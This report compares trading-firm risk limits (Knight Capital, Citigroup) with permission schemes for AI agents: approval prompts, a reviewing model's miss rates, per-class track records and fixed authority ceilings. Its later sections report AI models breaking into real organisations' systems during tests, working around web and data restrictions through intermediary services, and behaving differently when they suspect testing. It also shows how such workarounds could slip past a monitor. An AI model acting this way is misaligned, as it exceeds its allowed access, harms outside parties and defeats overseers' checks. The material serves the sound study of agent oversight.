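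The unwanted positions totalled $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit. They grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, and at that pace would have passed the limit within the first second. Knight lost about seven cents for each dollar of these positions. At the same rate, it would have lost about $140,000 if the positions had stopped at the limit, and about $10 million if an automatic limit had taken a full minute to stop the orders.

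Knight was capable of using the technology, since one of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies. But when staff assessed Knight's compliance in 2011, they mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the order-sending system itself malfunctioned. That October, Knight mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem without asking whether it could stop mistaken orders from other systems.

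The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the disaster. That check would have caught the missed server, but an automatic limit would also have limited the damage from faults nobody had anticipated. Power Peg was last used so long ago that the system's recent record contained no evidence about it. The Ariane 5 accident showed that old code can stay dangerous for years in other industries too.

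Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). Its parent company had merged with the trading firm GETCO in July 2013.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

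The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explains why the trader didn't notice. A price feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price of a unit. The field the trader checked therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

The software then displayed 711 warnings in a single box, with only the first 18 lines visible. Some were *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override. The rest were *soft blocks*, and the trader dismissed all of these without scrolling down. The basket passed through several more controls:

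| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | $444 billion |
| Left after the hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Still available after automatic suspensions | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of European shares fell by 4% within five minutes. The loss could have been far larger, but the algorithm was spreading its sales over the day, and the trader cancelled the order after 14 minutes. By contrast, Knight's system had sent its orders as fast as it could.

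The main hard block applied a $2 billion limit to each stock separately. The basket contained 349 orders averaging about $1.3 billion, and most were below the limit. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the value of a whole basket since 2013. By 2022 that limit was $4 billion, nearly 70 times the intended sale and less than a hundredth of the mistaken one. The same limit in London would have stopped the entire order.

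Human monitoring did little to help. The team that usually watched these orders was on leave and had handed the job to another desk, which did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Staff on that desk called colleagues and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, had been warning Citigroup about its controls since 2018. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) shows how easily limits can weaken. Over 13 months, traders made about 985 changes, including 31 increases, to one limit in a price-quoting system without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed. Citigroup's auditors had found in 2020 that nobody was checking whether traders had good reasons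 to override soft blocks.

In 2021 Citigroup switched off a check because another system already performed it. A software bug then disabled other safeguards, including the one against duplicate orders. That May the trading system generated more than a million orders for one company's shares before staff stopped it. Removing a safeguard that seems redundant can be risky if nobody tests what else depends on it.

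The FCA found that Citigroup had failed to set effective hard blocks, design usable warnings and monitor the orders properly. The PRA reached similar conclusions and criticised the firm for testing each system separately instead of how an order moved through all of them. Together, the two regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million.

### The cost of hard limits

Hard limits sometimes block legitimate trades. In May 2018, a client asked Citigroup to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, which involved buying and selling the same number of shares at the day's closing price. The two trades should have cancelled out, but the exchange rejected both because it capped orders at €20 million.

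Citigroup's staff split the purchase into two orders and sent the first, for two million shares, just before the market closed. They were too late to send the second, and they hadn't noticed that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The large purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit triggered the problem, but most of the fault lay in how Citigroup handled the rejection. Citigroup later changed its software to check exchange limits in advance.

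Even if a hard limit caused a loss like this twice a year, it would pay for itself by preventing one loss as large as Knight's every 85 years, or one as large as Citigroup's about every nine years. Most blocked trades should cost much less, since a trader can usually split an order or ask someone else to approve it. This calculation also excludes harm to other people. Knight's trades contributed to price changes of more than 5% in 75 stocks, and some investors got worse prices as a result.

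Limits set close to normal business are harder to justify. In March 2020, when the pandemic made share prices unusually volatile, Citigroup raised the price movement that would suspend an order from 5% to 15%. The change was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed it for the next two years. At the old setting, the control would have stopped more of the mistaken sales in 2022. An increase with an expiry date would have kept most of the benefit.

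Brokers raised other objections when the SEC proposed its rule. One predicted that maintaining the checks would cost more than $1 million a year, and another put the cost of suitable systems at over $2 million. The SEC replied that most firms already had much of what they needed and would pay far less. Firms also worried that the checks would reject genuine orders that looked like duplicates, or overstate the risk from strategies in which few orders lead to trades. The SEC let brokers consider a customer's order history when looking for duplicates, and count an order at less than its full value if a reasonable model showed it was unlikely to lead to a trade.

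Limits had a more serious drawback in 2007, when lenders' limits forced many funds to sell at once and each fund's sales increased the others' losses. A limit that only stops an algorithm from taking on larger positions does not have this effect. Funds can also leave more room between their usual positions and the point at which lenders will make them sell, although this lowers their returns in good years.

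The market access rule is still the main American requirement for these checks in 2026, and DFIN's *SEC Rule 15c3-5* (2026) explains it to firms that must comply. The British rules that Citigroup broke require trading limits and effective controls against mistaken orders. The European Union's MiFID II law, which has applied since 2018, has similar requirements for firms that use trading algorithms.

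These rules generally leave each firm to choose the amounts, as the owner of an AI agent must when setting a spending limit. This is sensible because an order that is safe for a large bank could ruin a small broker, but it also lets a firm set a limit far too high to be useful. Three days after its trading error, Citigroup cut its limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

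## AI agents and the permissions they are given

A trading algorithm can only buy and sell, so a few numbers are enough to describe most of its authority. An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, connected to tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a company's payment system, so it can take many more kinds of action. Within a minute, it might read a document, delete a folder and email a customer.

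The software around the model controls its permissions. With a coding agent, which writes and tests computer programs, approval usually works like this:

1. The user describes a task.
2. The model proposes an action, such as a command that deletes a folder.
3. The software compares the action with its rules, then runs it, refuses it or asks the user.
4. The model receives the result and proposes its next action.

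The user can approve a single action, approve all later actions of the same kind, or turn off approval requests entirely, which is known as full auto-approval. Full auto-approval moves the agent from level 5 to about level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Owners can also run an agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can access regardless of who approves its actions.

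### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks for approval of each action unless the user changes the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

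Anthropic thinks that people gradually come to trust an agent, so instead of checking each step in advance, they intervene when something goes wrong. It adds that some people may simply be changing a default setting they never liked.

A changing mix of users could produce the same rise even if nobody's habits changed. Suppose two-thirds of new users auto-approve 10% of their sessions and soon stop using the tool, while the other third auto-approve 40% from the first day and keep using it. New users would then average 20% and experienced users 40%. The study compares accounts with different amounts of experience, so it can't easily rule this out. The user base was changing, since it doubled between January and mid-February 2026. In a later study of about 235,000 people, Anthropic examined whether those without formal coding experience could direct the agent through complex work. People without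 that experience may be unable to judge the commands they approve.

Fatigue could also explain part of the rise. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of permission prompts and over time stop paying close attention to them. The acceptance rate doesn't prove inattention, because careful users would also accept 93% of proposals if the other 7% were bad. Anthropic could test for inattention by planting some obviously wrong but harmless proposals and checking whether users reject them.

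The rise in interruptions suggests that fatigue isn't the whole explanation, since people who have stopped paying attention have little reason to interrupt more. The rise is weaker evidence of careful supervision, because users who no longer get prompts have to interrupt to stop a bad action that a new user could refuse at the prompt. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of cases), but in 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

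All three explanations are probably partly right. The study can't show whether the agent had earned its users' trust, because it doesn't compare their choices with how often the agent made mistakes for them. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while they went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3. This is consistent with earned trust, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

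Anthropic concludes that governments shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the 93% acceptance rate makes it plausible. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt people much less. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8% seemed irreversible, which would mean about eight prompts per 1,000 actions.

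### A model that reviews the agent

People who tired of Claude Code's permission prompts could either set up a sandbox, which takes work for each new tool, or skip all permission checks, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. The company had already logged cases in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared code, or tried to change a live database. It therefore built *auto mode*, in which a second AI model handles most approvals.

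In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in its own project without review, because the user can inspect and reverse the edits. A reviewing model checks riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting websites. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. A quick filter checks each action first, and the reviewing model examines any action it flags more carefully.

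Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff's sessions and on 52 real actions that went dangerously beyond what the user had authorised:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and careful review | 0.4% | 17% |

The careful review removes most false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. It missed about nine of the 52 in the test, and with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The test also included only dangerous actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later. It left out those that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

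In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a project, for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to permanent deletions.

Anthropic describes auto mode as much safer than no checks but arguably worse than a person who reads every prompt carefully. Most users probably fall in between, and Anthropic doesn't report how many dangerous actions users catch. If 10,000 actions included ten dangerous ones, auto mode's reviewer would stop about eight and block about 40 harmless actions. A tired user who answered all 10,000 prompts and caught only five of the dangerous ones would do worse with far more effort.

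### A separate record for each kind of action

Auto mode checks an action against what the user asked for, regardless of how well the agent has performed before. Other designs use the agent's track record to determine when it can stop asking for approval.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, proposes widening an agent's authority for one class of action at a time. Restarting a service and replacing a password are separate classes, so even hundreds of successful restarts don't count towards permission to replace passwords. For each class, the owner records what the agent proposed, whether a person approved, changed or rejected it, and how it turned out, including problems that appear later. Rejected proposals stay in the count, and corrected proposals don't count as unmodified approvals.

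Each record applies only to one version of the model, its instructions and the surrounding software. If any of these changes, the owner has to decide whether the record still supports the agent's authority. This applies the "same system" condition strictly, but it could take a lot of work if the vendor updates the model often. Jarmak also keeps a permanent human check on actions that are irreversible or could do widespread damage.

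Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, put numbers on a similar scheme, which they have built into a product that they sell. They use the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence, and each rejection sets the count back to zero:

| Class of action | Tolerated failure rate | Clean runs needed in a row | Average number of reviews to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, tests, documentation | 10% | 29 | 202 |
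| Ordinary commands | 5% | 59 | 392 |
| Business logic, merging code | 2% | 149 | 965 |
| Deployment, passwords, destructive commands | none | never enough | – |

The last column, which assumes that the agent fails at exactly the tolerated rate, shows a weakness in the rule. An agent that gets 5% of commands wrong will eventually produce 59 correct ones in a row, after 392 reviews on average. One that gets 10% wrong will too, after about 5,000. The 95% confidence applies to a single attempt at 59 clean runs, but the rule lets the agent try repeatedly until it succeeds. An owner could avoid the problem by counting all results since the last repair instead of only the latest streak.

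Taneja and Weber also acknowledge that a clean run shows how the agent performs with a reviewer, as with the invoice program and its clerk, but the owner needs to know how it will perform without one. They know of no way to learn this from the log alone. Jarmak's record of corrections and later outcomes helps with errors that somebody eventually notices.

The reviews also have to actually happen. Jarmak audited an approval queue that was supposed to hold actions for a person to review, and found that some scripts skipped it if a component was missing.

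### A ceiling that no record can raise

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) considers agents that change as they work, for example by storing memories, adding tools or handing tasks to other agents. In the proposed design, a user who grants permission sets the agent's starting authority, a list of changes after which the permission remains valid, and a ceiling on what the agent may do. The agent's authority can shrink at any time. Evidence of good performance can increase it, but never beyond the ceiling, which only a new decision by the user can raise.

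Their central condition is that a system may base authority on performance only if it also has "a bound that no performance can move". They require this bound because agents often produce the evidence about their own performance. A coding agent that gains authority by passing tests, for example, may also be able to change the tests. If the owner wants a stricter guarantee than the bound provides, some of the evidence must come from outside the agent's control, such as an independent evaluation or a person's signature.

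The proof that the ceiling holds follows a single action through this chain, in which ⊆ means "lies within":

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ current authority ⊆ ceiling

It assumes that a monitor outside the agent's control checks every action that could affect something protected. The steps are as follows:

- The actual effects lie within the requested effects if the monitor's description of the request covers everything the action will really do.
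- The requested effects lie within the current authority because the monitor refuses any other request.
- The current authority lies within the ceiling because the software removes anything above the ceiling from a proposed increase.

The action's effects must therefore lie within the ceiling on the agent's authority. An agent can give a helper only authority that it has itself, so the ceiling also applies to helpers. The argument applies to each action separately, so it holds however many actions the agent takes and however much the agent changes between them. The argument does not rely on the agent's track record, so a forged record could at worst raise the agent's authority to the ceiling.

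The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. Suppose an update makes a company's testing tool send its results to an outside server, and the monitor doesn't register the change. Each time the agent asks to run a test, the monitor allows it and data leaves the company. Zhang and Zhang use a similar example to show that the number of effects above the ceiling then has no limit.

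The guarantee covers individual effects, not combinations of them. An agent permitted to read a secret and to send messages could reveal the secret without exceeding its authority. Zhang and Zhang have no general method for choosing the ceiling and have not yet measured how the design performs with real agents.

### From testing to deployment

Suppose a company's coding agent has repaired 300 failing tests without an error, working on a copy of the code that customers never see. The company now asks it to deploy its repairs to the online shop. The agent's model, instructions and tools have not changed, so a check for changes would find none, just as a version check would have passed the alignment software on Ariane 5.

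The 300 repairs support an error rate below about 1%. Even if that rate applied to deployment, 200 deployments could include two bad ones. A bad repair might waste ten minutes of a developer's time in testing, but once deployed to the shop it might block payments for an afternoon. The error rate for deployments could also be higher, because the record doesn't include any.

Under Jarmak's design, deployment is a new class of action with no track record, and a person approves each deployment. The agent could eventually deploy alone unless the owner puts deployment under the permanent human check, as Taneja and Weber do.

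Zhang and Zhang treat the move from testing to deployment as a change, even though the agent is the same. If the user's permission covers only editing and testing, the software suspends it. If the user has allowed deployment to a trial copy of the shop and no further, the agent can deploy to the copy, but even 30,000 clean repairs wouldn't let it deploy to the real shop.

The ceiling gives less protection if it allows the agent to act on the real shop, because a careless owner could then accept repaired tests as evidence that the agent is ready to deploy. Keeping a separate record for each class of action would prevent that mistake. The two designs therefore seem to work best together, with each record used to set the agent's authority for that class of action, up to a fixed ceiling.

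An agent's authority may also need to shrink even when the agent hasn't changed. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent that passed its evaluation in calm markets. When prices become volatile, the authorization software could lower the agent's trading limits or require a person's approval. It would also reject an order that the agent had queued under the old limits but not yet sent. Shajari has tested this only with a simulated broker.

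### Failures that nobody had counted

According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Anthropic searched its evaluation records for unauthorised internet access only after an incident at its rival OpenAI. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had found three cases, in about 141,000 test runs, in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

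An earlier search had missed a fourth case, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Before the July search, there were no known break-ins in those 141,000 runs. A count of zero would have given an upper bound on the break-in rate of about one in 47,000, which was the actual rate. Counting the three break-ins raises the upper bound to about one in 18,000. The rate was presumably higher among the misconfigured runs, since a single outside partner had built all the evaluations involved.

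Keeping a separate record for each class of action wouldn't have revealed these failures unless somebody had looked for them. A ceiling could have prevented them, but only if something outside the model enforced it. The intended limit, "no internet access", was written in the instructions, but the network didn't enforce it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases on real websites. Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have and worked around restrictions on data access. It also used other online services to get around the limits of its web tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

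An ordinary log might show a workaround as a successful web request, which would make the agent's track record look better. The workaround could also defeat a ceiling if the monitor received only the address of an intermediary service and not that of the page the agent was fetching through it. The proof requires the request to cover everything the action does, and in this case it would not.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. This protects other people's websites, but it also changes the conditions under which models are tested. A clean record without live access is weaker evidence of how a model will behave when it has that access.

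Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training after the summer's incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Future evaluations will therefore record how the model and the blocker perform together. To judge the model separately, Anthropic would need to count each blocked attempt as a failure by the model, just as blown fuses on the Therac-20 radiation therapy machine were signs of software errors.

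### Low risk because of limited ability

A model can also have a clean record because it isn't capable of doing much harm. That record is no longer reassuring once a more capable model takes over. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. Even with better support, the conclusion would not have applied to more capable models.

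Suppose an agent tries to get around a restriction in one session out of 1,000, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Its owner will see one breach in a million sessions. If a more capable version tries just as often but succeeds half the time, the owner will see one breach in 2,000 sessions, 500 times as many. The owner could foresee this risk from a record of the old version's attempts, but not from its record of breaches.

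Jarmak's design deals with part of the problem, because a new model version reopens the question of whether the old record applies. Zhang and Zhang's ceiling holds regardless of why the agent behaves well. However, their proof assumes that the agent can't tamper with the monitor, which also becomes less safe to assume as agents become more capable.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluations provide most of the evidence about actions too dangerous to try for real. That evidence is weaker if a model classifies its situation as a likely test, because it may then behave differently than in real use.

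Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs and suspects a test in 960 of them. If suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour, the record supports a failure rate below 0.3%. If the model behaves well only because it suspects a test, only the other 40 runs are relevant, and its failure rate when it doesn't suspect one could be as high as 7.2%. Even fewer runs may be relevant if the model sometimes suspects a test without mentioning it.

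A model doesn't always behave better when it suspects it is being tested. The summer's incidents happened in evaluations where the model was told it was in a simulation, which could have made it more likely to attack. Anthropic checked this by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

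Records from ordinary work, like those Jarmak recommends, partly avoid the problem because the tasks are real. The company with the online shop can learn from them whether its agent repairs tests well, but it can't safely find out that way whether the agent would ever delete the customer database. A trial with a fake database would be safe, but the agent might recognise it as fake. It would be better to give the agent no means of deleting the real one.
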